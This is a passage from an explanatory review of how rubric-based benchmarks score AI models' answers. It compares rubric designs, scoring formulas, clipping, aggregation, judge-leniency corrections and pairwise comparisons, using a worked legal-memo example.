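The memo that gives the notice period as 30 days can earn at most 17 points. If it also tells the client to stop buying after 30 days, it loses another 6. A judge might also withhold the 5 points for the recommendation, since ending the contract that early is not a permitted course. A reviewer should ask the writer to decide in advance whether such a memo earns them. The memo that omits the need for written notice loses nothing, because no criterion covers it. A working rubric would be longer, as the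 legal rubrics in *PRBench* have a median of 17 criteria.

Published rubrics mix open and fixed criteria in the same way, and small differences in wording determine whether a criterion is open or fixed. One *PRBench* task is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets in a crisis. One of its criteria requires at least two "of the following" payment tactics, so a sound tactic that isn't on the list gets no credit. Another requires at least three numerical warning signs and introduces its list with "e.g.", so signs that aren't on the list can also count. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, make criteria tied to specific examples optional unless the task requires those examples.

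A rubric can also require a complete list. In *GDP.xlsx*, 39 of the 70 rubrics contain one criterion that requires every item in a set and another that forbids any other item. A response that omits an item fails the first criterion, and one that adds a false item fails the second, so graders can tell which error occurred. Exact match would mark both responses wrong without separating the two errors.

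### Three benchmarks compared

*ResearchRubrics* and *PRBench* have a separate rubric for each task. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one set of criteria for all tasks in its benchmark, MBABench-2.0.

| | ResearchRubrics | PRBench | MBABench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 research questions | 1,100 legal and financial questions | 101 financial spreadsheets to build |
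| Criteria in total | 2,593 | 19,356 | 129 |
| Criteria per task | 20 to 43 | 10 to 30 | 105 to 126 |
| Weights | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | four levels of importance within 12 weighted categories |

Three people worked on each task in *ResearchRubrics*. The first wrote the question and the rubric, the second commented until the two agreed, and the third made final changes. They were skilled at designing tasks and chose topics they knew, but were not specialists in each field. *PRBench* relied on 182 professionals, who based their questions on their own work or on what clients ask them. All the legal writers had law degrees, and each finance writer had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for financial analysts, or at least six years of experience.

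Sharma and colleagues also divide criteria into mandatory ones, with weights of ±4 or ±5, and optional ones. They point out that a report can score 60% because it lacks something essential or because it only lacks polish, and the division shows which. For implicit requirements, most of the failures they found were on optional criteria. However, the label does not change the score, so a report can fail a mandatory criterion and make up the points elsewhere.

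For MBABench-2.0, finance experts wrote 93 criteria that apply to every spreadsheet and 36 that apply only to some. One of the 36 requires a single cell to set the start date for the whole model, which matters only if the model covers a period of time. Each criterion gets 12, 5, 2 or 1 points according to its importance, and each category has a fixed share of the score. A criterion's share is

share of score = category's share × criterion's points / points of all applicable criteria in the category

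The category for assumptions, for example, counts for 7% of the score. The start-date criterion has 5 of the category's 11.9 points and so counts for 2.9%. (The total is not a whole number because nine criteria that the input file already largely satisfies count for only 35% of their points.)

Fixed shares prevent a topic from gaining weight just because the experts wrote many criteria about it. Formatting has 36 criteria and accuracy has three, but formatting counts for 9.5% of the score and accuracy for 19%. *PRBench* has no such limit, so the three overlapping criteria about the officer's privacy add up to 24 points.

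### Criteria for one task or for many

Poeltl and colleagues object that rubrics written separately for each task repeat the same basic requirements, cost a lot to write and vary from one writer to the next. They also argue that nobody can test a judge on each of tens of thousands of criteria. Because their own criteria are shared across tasks, they could test their judge on all 109 that it applies, using one sound and one faulty spreadsheet for each. For a new task, they can reuse the same criteria and only need to decide which of the 36 conditional ones apply.

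Criteria shared across tasks can describe only what good work of a given type has in common. Much of the MBABench-2.0 rubric concerns structure and format, and an agent that returned the input file unchanged would score around 50%. Only one criterion tests whether the final results are right. A program compares the agent's answers with stored ones, allowing for rounding and differences in display, and a single wrong answer fails the criterion. One task has 130 stored answers. The knowledge specific to each task is therefore in the 101 spreadsheets that experts solved in advance, rather than in the rubric.

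Good spreadsheets also follow different conventions, such as whether to show costs as negative numbers. Poeltl and colleagues chose one option for each convention and gave every agent these house standards, much as firms do with new employees. This makes the verdicts comparable by removing valid alternatives from the task. The same approach would not suit the legal memo, because a firm can tell its lawyers how to format a memo but not what to recommend. With a shared criterion, the judge would also have to find the 90 days in the contract.

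Several benchmarks combine shared criteria with criteria written for each task. Before writing rubrics for *LexRubric*, the experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as missing facts or urgent deadlines, and then added criteria for each question. In *FinProBench*, a new task takes 60–70% of its criteria from a rubric for the whole occupation. Wang and colleagues estimate that this reduces the work per task from about four hours to 35 minutes. However, models do most of the writing, and the 20 tasks published so far each belong to a different occupation, so none of them share an occupational rubric yet.

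The occupational rubrics also separated the responses only weakly. Documents by human professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100, and those by three AI systems averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping margins of error. The AI documents may really have been close in quality to the professionals' documents, or the shared criteria may have been too general to show the difference.

### What a rubric costs

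Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, say that having experts write them is prohibitively expensive. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per task. Samaya's experts spent more than 8,000 hours on 3,000 questions, or less than three hours per question. These totals probably don't cover the same work. For example, MBABench-2.0 took about 2,095 hours despite having only 129 criteria, because its total includes creating the tasks.

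*LexRubric* reports that three rounds of expert work on 872 tasks cost about $154,000, or $177 per task. Once a rubric was finished, an expert charged about $1.50 to score six models' responses to one task. Most of the expense therefore comes before any model is tested, and each further model adds little. This favours rubrics for a benchmark that will be used to test many models over several years. It helps less if the tasks change often, because each new task needs a new rubric. To save time, *Xpertbench* has a model draft each rubric before experts rewrite it and assign the weights.

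## How criterion verdicts become a task score

The same verdicts can give quite different rubric scores, depending on the formula that combines them. For example, Response A, a memo on the supply contract, identifies the right clause and gives the notice period as 90 days, but tells the company to stop buying at once, which would breach the contract. Response B, another memo on the same contract, doesn't identify the clause, but it recommends negotiating an exit, gives reasons, states the notice period correctly and warns that the supplier will want a payment for early release.

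| Weight | Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | identifies the clause that governs termination | met | not met |
| +5 | recommends a course the contract permits, with reasons | not met | met |
| +3 | states the notice period correctly | met | met |
| +2 | names a cost of the chosen course | not met | met |
| −6 | advises a step that would itself breach the contract | met | not met |
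| | Total points | 7 | 10 |

For a fault, "met" means that the response commits it.

### Dividing by the positive points

A common formula divides the total by the points for all the merits:

rubric score = T / P, where T = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and P is the sum of the positive weights. Response A scores 7/20 = 0.35 and Response B scores 10/20 = 0.50. A perfect memo scores 1, a blank page scores 0, and a memo that contains only the bad advice scores −6/20 = −0.30.

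Because P leaves out the faults, a fault lowers the score more when the merits total fewer points. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests AI agents that search the medical literature to answer 65 clinical questions. An agent loses 6 points if it cites a source that it made up or did not retrieve. Gumus made this penalty large enough to outweigh the 5 points for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. The merits total between 10 and 12 points, depending on the question, so the same fault lowers the score by 0.60 on some questions and by 0.50 on others.

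### Rescaling between the lowest and highest totals

The score also depends on whether the rubric subtracts points for a fault or awards points for avoiding it. Suppose the writer of the contract rubric replaces the −6 criterion with a merit worth +6, "advises no step that would breach the contract". The memos and the judge's opinion stay the same, but Response A now earns 13 of 26 points, or 0.50, and Response B earns 16 of 26, or 0.62.

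Akyürek and colleagues give this as a reason for a second formula in *PRBench*:

rescaled score = (T + N) / (P + N)

N is the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights, which is 6 here. The lowest possible total is −N and the highest is P, so the formula gives a response's position within that range. With the original wording, Response A scores (7 + 6)/(20 + 6) = 0.50 and Response B scores (10 + 6)/(20 + 6) = 0.62. These match the scores from the reworded rubric, so the wording no longer affects the score. Akyürek and colleagues warn that without such a correction, rubric builders would lower average scores just by adding negatively weighted criteria or rewording positive criteria as negative ones.

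Rescaling has drawbacks. A blank page now earns 6/26 = 0.23 because it contains no bad advice. If the rubric writer adds a −4 penalty for a fault that neither memo contains, their scores rise to 0.57 and 0.67. Each penalty also lowers the score by less. The bad advice now lowers it by 0.23 instead of 0.30, and the effect is larger in a rubric with many penalties. The penalties in *EvidenceAgentBench* add up to 18 points, so on a question with 12 positive points, an invented source would lower the score by 0.20 under the rescaled formula instead of 0.50.

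Within one task, both formulas put responses in the same order. Across tasks they may not. Suppose two tasks each have 20 points for merits, but the faults add up to 6 points in one task and 20 in the other:

| | Task with 6 fault points | Task with 20 fault points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, divided by positive points | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Model Y, divided by positive points | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
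| Model X, rescaled | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Model Y, rescaled | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Model Y leads before rescaling and Model X afterwards, because rescaling halves the difference between them on the task with more fault points.

Akyürek and colleagues divide by the positive points for their main results. They rescale only when they compare categories of criteria, such as legal accuracy or practical usefulness. For some tasks, every criterion in a category describes a fault, so there are no positive points to divide by.

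### Where to clip negative scores

Many builders don't want to report negative scores, so they clip them, replacing anything below 0 with 0. They can clip each response's score or only the final average, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a model's memo on the supply contract contains only the bad advice and scores −0.30, and its response to another task scores 0.75. Clipping each score first gives an average of 0.375, compared with 0.225 if the builders clip only the final average.

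clipping each response: (0 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.375

clipping the average: (−0.30 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.225, which needs no clipping

A second model that scores 0.30 on both tasks averages 0.30 either way, so it ranks below the first model if the builder clips each response's score and above it if the builder clips only the average.

Papers that reuse HealthBench's scoring rule differ on whether they clip each response's score or only the average. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, allow negative scores for single conversations and clip only the average. Akyürek and colleagues, who also cite HealthBench for their rule, do the same. But Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give code that clips each response's score, and Gumus sets a floor of 0 for each answer, "following HealthBench".

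Clipping each response's score can never produce a lower benchmark score than clipping the average, so it would be unfair to compare a model scored one way with a model scored the other. The gap depends on how many responses score below 0. In Shi and colleagues' tests on HealthBench, versions of the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0 or less on a substantial share of their responses.

A response with useful content can score below 0, as in one of the worked examples from Ravichandran and colleagues. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping. The response recommends fluids (+7) but omits the exact dose of a clotting drug (+8) and does not tell the clinician to call for help. This last omission counts twice, because the response loses the +10 available for that advice and also receives −10 for leaving it out. The response scores (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12, which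 becomes 0 if the builder clips each response's score at 0. Rescaling the possible range of −10 to 25 onto 0 to 1 would give 7/35 = 0.20.

Clipping negative response scores to zero gives a harmful memo the same score as a blank page, so a benchmark meant to measure safety should probably not do it. But without a floor, one bad answer can cancel the credit for several good ones. With penalties as large as those in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a single answer could in principle score −1.8. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not clip scores and keeps negative task scores in its averages.

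### Rubrics with only penalties

Some rubrics list only faults, such as a safety checklist of things a memo must not do. P is then 0, and the usual formula fails. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a paper about software for rubric grading, use a separate formula for this case:

penalty-only score = 1 + T / N

Every response starts at 1 and loses a share of the score for each fault. Suppose a checklist penalizes two faults, with −6 for advising a breach and −4 for inventing a contract clause. A memo whose only fault is an invented clause scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. The rescaled formula gives the same result because the two formulas are identical when P is 0.

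*Autorubric* goes back to dividing by the positive points as soon as a rubric has one merit, and it clips each response's score, so adding a merit can change scores abruptly. Suppose the rubric writer adds +1 for addressing the client by name. A memo that does so but invents a clause now totals −3, which becomes 0 after division by the single positive point and clipping. The same memo scored 0.60 before the merit was added. The rescaled formula would give it 7/11 = 0.64, so that formula is safer for rubrics with many faults and few merits.

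An empty answer gets full marks on a penalty-only rubric, so the builder has to pair the rubric with a check that the response does the task. Gumus tested for unearned credit by giving the judge an empty answer for every criterion. The judge should have returned "not met" each time, but on 14 of 30 questions in the first run, it applied the penalty for refusing to answer. After Gumus reworded this criterion to require an explicit refusal, the judge returned "not met" for all 745 criteria.

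### Criteria that do not apply

A criterion may not apply to every task. *EvidenceAgentBench* gives one point for stating a reason why the evidence is uncertain, but only 34 of the 65 questions come from reviews whose summaries give such a reason. Gumus leaves the criterion out of the other rubrics, so they have fewer positive points. The MBABench-2.0 rubrics also leave out criteria that don't apply to a particular spreadsheet. Because the builder decides this before any model answers, every model is graded on the same criteria for a given task.

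It is harder to decide what to do when a criterion applies but the judge cannot tell whether a response meets it. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge return "cannot assess" and let the user choose what happens next. The software can, for example, skip the criterion or keep it with a value fixed in advance. Suppose the judge doesn't know enough about the market to say whether the cost in Response B is real:

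| Treatment of the +2 criterion | Score for Response B |
|---|---|
| count it as met | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| skip it | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| count it as not met | 8/20 = 0.40 |

Skipping a criterion can give two responses to the same task different denominators. It can also reward vagueness. Response A names no cost and scores 0.35. If it had hinted at one so unclearly that the judge skipped the criterion, it would have scored 7/18 = 0.39.

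### Partial credit for a criterion

Verdicts need not be yes or no. For Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, a benchmark of 149 tasks in which models adapt published laboratory protocols, the judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The formula stays the same, except that the verdict becomes a fraction:

vᵢ = points given / highest possible points

If Response B recommends negotiating but gives weak reasons, a judge could give it 1 out of 2 on the recommendation. It would then earn 2.5 of the 5 points, for a total score of 7.5/20, or about 0.38. With yes-or-no verdicts, it would score either 0.50 or 0.25, depending on how strict the judge was about reasons.

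Wu and colleagues use a finer scale, from 0 for absent to 4 for fully present, and apply it to faults as well. In their example, a response scores 4 on a merit worth 10 points and 2 on a merit worth 5 points, and 3 on a fault worth −10:

score = (10 × 4 + 5 × 2 − 10 × 3) / (4 × 15) = 20/60 = 0.33

If the judge had to give yes-or-no verdicts instead, the result would depend on the lowest rating that counts as "yes". If only a 4 counts, the response keeps the 10 points and avoids the penalty, which gives 0.67. If a 3 is enough, the penalty cancels the 10 points and the score is 0. Partial credit avoids such jumps, but the judge may not apply a fine scale consistently. Sivakumar and colleagues chose only three levels to keep the judge's scores stable.

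### Gates and all-criteria pass

All the formulas so far allow compensation. Response A earns 0.35 even though it tells the client to breach the contract. A builder who considers this unacceptable can make a requirement a gate:

gated score = g × rubric score, where g is 1 if the response meets every gate and 0 otherwise

The strictest version is all-criteria pass, which gives 1 if the response meets every required criterion and commits no fault, and 0 otherwise. For the two memos, the scores would be:

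| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| no gate | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| gate: must not advise a breach | 0 | 0.50 |
| gate: must identify the clause | 0.35 | 0 |
| all-criteria pass | 0 | 0 |

Which memo scores higher depends on which criterion is the gate. A lawyer might require the clause because every other statement in the memo relies on it, while the client might care only about not being sued.

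In three benchmarks of Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index, a single failure can reduce a task's score to zero. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change open-source software, gives a score of zero if any check marked as blocking fails. AutomationBench-AA, which tests automated workflows in business software, gives no credit for a task if the model violates a guardrail (a rule about what it must not do). GDP.pdf passes a task only if every criterion is met.

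The all-criteria pass rule becomes stricter as a rubric gets longer. A model with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of the five contract criteria would pass 59% of the time. With 17 criteria, the median for *PRBench*'s legal rubrics, it would pass 17% of the time. The rule is therefore sensible for a long rubric only if the rubric clearly separates required criteria from optional ones.

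### From task scores to a benchmark score

Most of these benchmarks then average the task scores, with each task counting equally. *LifeSearch* divides the points a report earns by the points available for its task, then averages over all 203 tasks. Experts can therefore use larger or smaller weights without affecting the score, as long as the weights within a task are in the right proportion.

The alternative is to pool the criteria and divide all the points earned across the benchmark by all the points available:

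equal averaging = (T₁/P₁ + T₂/P₂ + … + Tₖ/Pₖ) / k

pooling = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ)

Averaging task scores equally and pooling all the criteria can give considerably different results if some rubrics are much longer than others. The tasks that Wu and colleagues used have between 16 and 77 criteria. Suppose all the criteria have the same weight, and a model meets 12 of the 16 in the shortest rubric and 22 of the 77 in the longest. Equal averaging gives (0.75 + 0.29)/2 = 0.52, and pooling gives 34/93 = 0.37. Pooling gives the lower score because the long task, on which the model did worse, counts almost five times as much as the short one. Equal averaging gives both tasks the same weight, so a criterion in the short rubric counts almost five times as much as one in the long rubric.

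Wu and colleagues used both equal averaging and pooling to test a workflow in which one model combines the answers of three others. They averaged the task scores equally to measure how good the combined answers were. To find out whether the workflow kept information that only one of the three models had supplied, they pooled the positive criteria that exactly one model's answer had met, ignoring the weights. The workflow's answers met 51.1% of these criteria, compared with 43.7% for a simpler method that merged the three answers in one step. Pooling suits this question because it concerns pieces of information. Equal averaging is usually better for estimating how well a model will do on the next task.

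### Repeated attempts and confidence intervals

A model can answer the same task differently each time, so many benchmarks average the scores from several attempts. Akyürek and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, and Sivakumar and colleagues ran each task ten times. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf five times, but runs each of the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA only once.

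Extra attempts make the average more precise, but only up to a point. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the benchmark is about, then

standard error = √((B² + W²/m) / k)

Here k is the number of tasks, m is the number of attempts per task, B is the standard deviation of a model's true scores across tasks, and W is the standard deviation of its scores across attempts at the same task. If B is 0.25 and W is 0.15, going from one attempt to ten on each of 100 tasks reduces the standard error only from 2.9 to 2.5 percentage points. Attempting 200 tasks once each would reduce it to 2.1 points with 200 responses instead of 1,000, but someone would have to write another 100 rubrics.

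Many researchers estimate a score's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the original set, and then recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If several tasks come from the same source, a model that gets the source wrong may fail all of them. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore draw from their 96 laboratory protocols, keeping each protocol's tasks together, instead of drawing from the 149 tasks individually. Gumus similarly keeps questions from the same medical review together.

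To compare two systems, Wu and colleagues repeatedly draw samples of tasks and calculate the difference between the systems' scores on each sample. Both systems are scored on the same tasks, so much of the variation from task difficulty cancels out. Their workflow beat Claude Opus 5, the best of the three models it drew on, by 0.47 points on a scale up to 100. The interval for that difference runs from −0.69 to 1.61 and includes zero, so the workflow may not be better. The workflow also beat merging the models' answers in one step by 1.87 points, with an interval of 0.33 to 3.48. These intervals don't account for mistakes the judge makes consistently.

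Repeated attempts can also be summarised by the best score instead of the average, which is more relevant to a scientist who can ask a model ten times and choose the best answer. Sivakumar and colleagues estimate the best score from k attempts by drawing k of the ten attempts at each task, taking the highest score and averaging over many draws. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were statistically indistinguishable with one attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead with ten because its answers varied more. These estimates are relevant only if the user can recognise the best answer, which may take as much expertise as writing one.

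### GIM: adjusting for the judge's confidence and leniency

The formulas so far use the judge's verdicts without adjustment. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) adjusts for how confident the judge is and how lenient it tends to be. The benchmark's 820 problems combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks for the building and day of the meeting it mentions. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so a good response points out that the letter is probably a forgery.

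Of these problems, 528 have rubrics, with a median of six criteria. For the other 292, the judge compares the response with a reference answer. Patel and colleagues write that they would now give every problem a rubric, because a right-or-wrong verdict gives no partial credit.

The criteria have no weights. For each one, the judge gives a score s between 0 and 1 and states its confidence c in that score, also between 0 and 1. The score for the response is

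(s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ) / n

For problems with a reference answer, n is 1. If the judge marks an answer correct with a confidence of 0.6, the answer scores 0.60, as if it were partly wrong. An answer it marks incorrect scores 0 however unsure the judge is, so low confidence can lower a score but never raise it.

Patel and colleagues call this a confidence-weighted average, but a weighted average would divide by the sum of the confidences instead of by n. Suppose a response to the historian fully meets all three criteria, and the judge's confidence is 1, 1 and 0.4. The *GIM* formula gives 2.4/3 = 0.80, and a weighted average would give 2.4/2.4 = 1. The *GIM* formula can be defended as caution, since an unsure judge may have accepted a wrong answer. But the judge's instructions define a confidence of 0 as a guess, so the formula gives no credit for guessed verdicts, even though some of them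 are right. It is also likely to penalise correct answers that are unusual enough to make the judge hesitate. To limit such effects, Patel and colleagues rewrote criteria that repeatedly drew low confidence from several judges.

Like *GDP.xlsx*, *GIM* uses criteria that a response meets by avoiding a fault. One problem asks for a paragraph explaining a chemistry problem to an expert friend. Its two criteria are that the response avoids unnecessary basics and that it avoids strained comparisons with the friend's job, so a response on an unrelated subject could meet both.

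The adjustment for leniency uses an item response model, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Five language models judged the responses of 52 combinations of a model and a thinking setting, and of a pilot group of people who used AI tools. This produced more than a million scores, which Patel and colleagues averaged over repeated attempts to get 203,800 values. They then converted each average p from the 0-to-1 scale to one without limits:

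y = ln(p′ / (1 − p′)), where p′ = 0.998p + 0.001

The small adjustment from p to p′ keeps y finite when p is exactly 0 or 1. A p of 0.5 becomes 0, and higher values of p become positive. The model then explains y as

y = a(θ − b) + γ + error

θ is the ability of the model under test and b is the difficulty of the problem. When the two are equal, a judge of average leniency is expected to give a score of 0.5. The discrimination a describes how steeply scores on the problem rise with ability. The last term, γ, is the judge's leniency, and the five values of γ add up to zero.

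Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge, with γ = 0.56, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was the strictest, with γ = −0.54. The model predicts that when an average judge would give 0.50, Gemini 3 Flash would give about 0.64 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 0.37. The judges' overall average scores differed by less, at most 8.2 percentage points, probably because the same shift hardly changes scores that are already close to 0 or 1.

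Once a, b and γ are known, anyone can calculate the ability of a new model from its scores:

θ = Σ a(y − γ + ab) / Σ a²

The sums run over all the problems and judges that have a score. Subtracting γ removes the judge's leniency. Instead of averaging problems equally, the formula weights each one in proportion to a², where a is its discrimination, or how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A problem with twice the discrimination therefore counts four times as much, whatever its practical importance.

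Patel and colleagues tested whether a single judge would be enough. Without the correction, using only Gemini 3 Flash would overstate abilities by an average of 0.36, and using only Claude 4.5 Haiku would understate them by 0.35, on a scale where the tested models span about three units. With the correction, the average error of a single judge was between 0.10 and 0.16, and no entry moved by more than three places out of 53. One judge can therefore place a new model roughly but cannot reliably separate close competitors, because the remaining error is two to three times the margin of ±0.05 that Patel and colleagues report for most models.

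The item response model also changes how failed attempts count. Sivakumar and colleagues give zero for refusals and badly formatted answers. Patel and colleagues treat attempts that fail for technical reasons, such as timeouts, as missing data. At its highest thinking setting, GPT 5.4 had technical failures on 2.3% of attempts, which pulled its plain average below that of the next setting down. With the failures excluded, the highest setting ranked first. Excluding failures is fair if they are unrelated to the problem, but it overstates a model's ability if the model runs out of time because it cannot find the answer.

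Using estimated abilities instead of plain averages makes little difference to the ranking of most models, since the two have a correlation of about 0.99. The main benefit is letting people compare results from different judges or from incomplete runs. The correction assumes that each judge is equally lenient towards every model, so it cannot remove a judge's preference for particular models. It also cannot remove errors that all five judges share, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human grades to check for such errors.

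## The case for judging the whole answer, and its direct tests against rubrics

A rubric can give points only for qualities its writer thought to list. Suppose two memos on the supply contract both earn all 20 points on the sample rubric. One goes through the options clause by clause and gives its recommendation on the last page. The other opens with the recommendation and points out that the company can use its right to leave on 90 days' notice to bargain for a cheaper exit. Most lawyers would probably prefer the memo with the bargaining advice, but few would have thought to write a criterion for it.

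*JudgmentBench* suggests that experienced lawyers may recognise qualities such as analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgment but find them hard to specify in advance. Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors choose between pairs of answers without knowing their source, and likewise see an advantage in this method over rubrics where quality is "a more elusive concept".

Supporters of comparisons also appeal to how people judge. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. Someone holding two parcels can usually say which is heavier without knowing what either weighs.

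### From single grades to a scale of comparisons

The simplest form of whole-answer judging is a single grade, such as a number from 1 to 5. It takes one judgment per response, and the grade doesn't depend on what other models wrote. But each judge has to decide what a 4 means. Nagl cites a 1968 study that had 17 law professors in the United States mark one set of essays with no scoring guide. Grades from one professor alone had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Averaging the grades of all 17, more graders than most benchmarks can pay for, raised the reliability to 0.96.

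In a pairwise comparison, a strict judge and a lenient one can agree on which memo is better even if they would grade both differently. The result is only a win or a loss, however, so the builder needs a way to turn many results into a scale. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a strength θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

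Suppose lawyers compare each pair of three memos 20 times:

| Pair | Actual result | Win rate under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 15 (75%) | 70% |
| B against C | B wins 12 (60%) | 55% |
| A against C | A wins 14 (70%) | 75% |

The results aren't fully consistent, because A beat B more often than it beat C, although B is stronger than C. The model therefore uses the strengths that make the actual results most probable, which are 0.65 for A, −0.22 for B and −0.43 for C. With these values, each memo's predicted number of wins equals its actual total, which is 29 for A.

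The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 1 to all three would not change them. Builders therefore often fix the sum at zero. Elo ratings use the same curve but multiply the differences by about 174, so A's lead of 1.08 over C corresponds to 188 Elo points.

Comparing every pair takes much more work as the number of responses grows. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the maximum as k(k − 1)/2 comparisons for k responses, while scoring them separately takes only k scores. Four responses need up to six comparisons, and 20 need up to 190. Builders can skip many of these, since the model can estimate how response A would do against response C from their results against response B.

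### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to give every model the same opponent. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's work with a human professional's, on tasks that come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For the 220 public tasks, experts in the occupation read the request and the source files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by the professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's.

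Experts thought the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, was at least as good as a person's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have long overtaken it. Comparing models with people helps readers judge whether any model does professional work, which they couldn't tell from a ranking of models alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that the benchmark has no upper limit, because they can replace the human work with stronger work once models win too often. But scores from before and after such a change are not comparable.

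Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and a grading model that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with the experts on 66%. A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

Agreement also depends on the material. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company sells this kind of assessment, report in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) that two people agree on about 85% of comparisons between children's essays, and that model judges agree with people on 82–83%.

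### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers under both methods

None of these figures shows whether comparisons work better than a rubric. *JudgmentBench* tested that directly on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks and expert-written rubrics owned by the legal software company Harvey. The 51 lawyers who judged the responses had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10.

Such a test needs a correct order that comes from neither method, so the researchers built the order into the responses. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions for each response set its analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance to the same level. They generated 50 versions per task and level. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared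 them in three pairs, then switched methods for the next task.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level response | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons did better on every measure, and the 95% intervals for the differences in correlation and win rate exclude zero. But the differences, 0.758 in correlation and under 13 percentage points in win rate, suggest advantages of very different sizes.

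To compute the rank correlation, the researchers pool all the lawyers' judgments on a task before checking the order of the levels. For comparisons, they estimate the strength of each level with a Bradley-Terry model, and for rubrics they average the scores. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. To compute the win rate, they instead check each individual lawyer's judgment of a pair of responses, and count a tie between rubric scores as half a win.

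Pooling comparisons turns a modest individual advantage into a large one. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison has an independent 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. With a 54% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97% of tasks and average rubric scores doing so in 57%.

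The correlation is therefore the better guide for a benchmark that collects many judgments per task, while the win rate is better for a firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two memos. Individual lawyers preferred the lower-level response in a third of comparisons, so neither figure shows that they were nearly always right.

Pooling graders' judgments removes only random errors. If a rubric tends to give the weaker response more points, adding graders makes the wrong ranking more likely. The same would happen with comparisons if lawyers shared a preference for something other than quality, and this experiment had an obvious candidate for such a preference.

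### How much of the advantage was length?

The higher-level response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a judge who always chose the longer response would have scored higher than every lawyer.

To measure the effect, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs again. The "excellent" response stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the weaker one so that it was now longer by roughly as many words as it had been shorter. The win rate of the "excellent" responses fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. *JudgmentBench* splits the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

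before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the advantage over chance. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps an "excellent" response as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only the length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model told to write a much longer memo may add useful analysis as well as padding. In legal work, a better answer can also be longer because it covers more exceptions.

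The formula implies a win rate of 57.0% for responses of equal length, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The comparison isn't quite fair to either method, because nobody scored the rewritten responses with the rubrics, and a longer memo also has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria.

Many lawyers also seem not to have read closely, given how quickly they judged. At a typical 240 words a minute, a lawyer could read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, but in half the pairs the two responses differed in length by almost 600 words or more. The times are short partly because each lawyer's three pairs used the same three responses, so by the third pair the lawyer had already seen both. For the same reason, the recorded time understates how long it takes to compare two unfamiliar memos.

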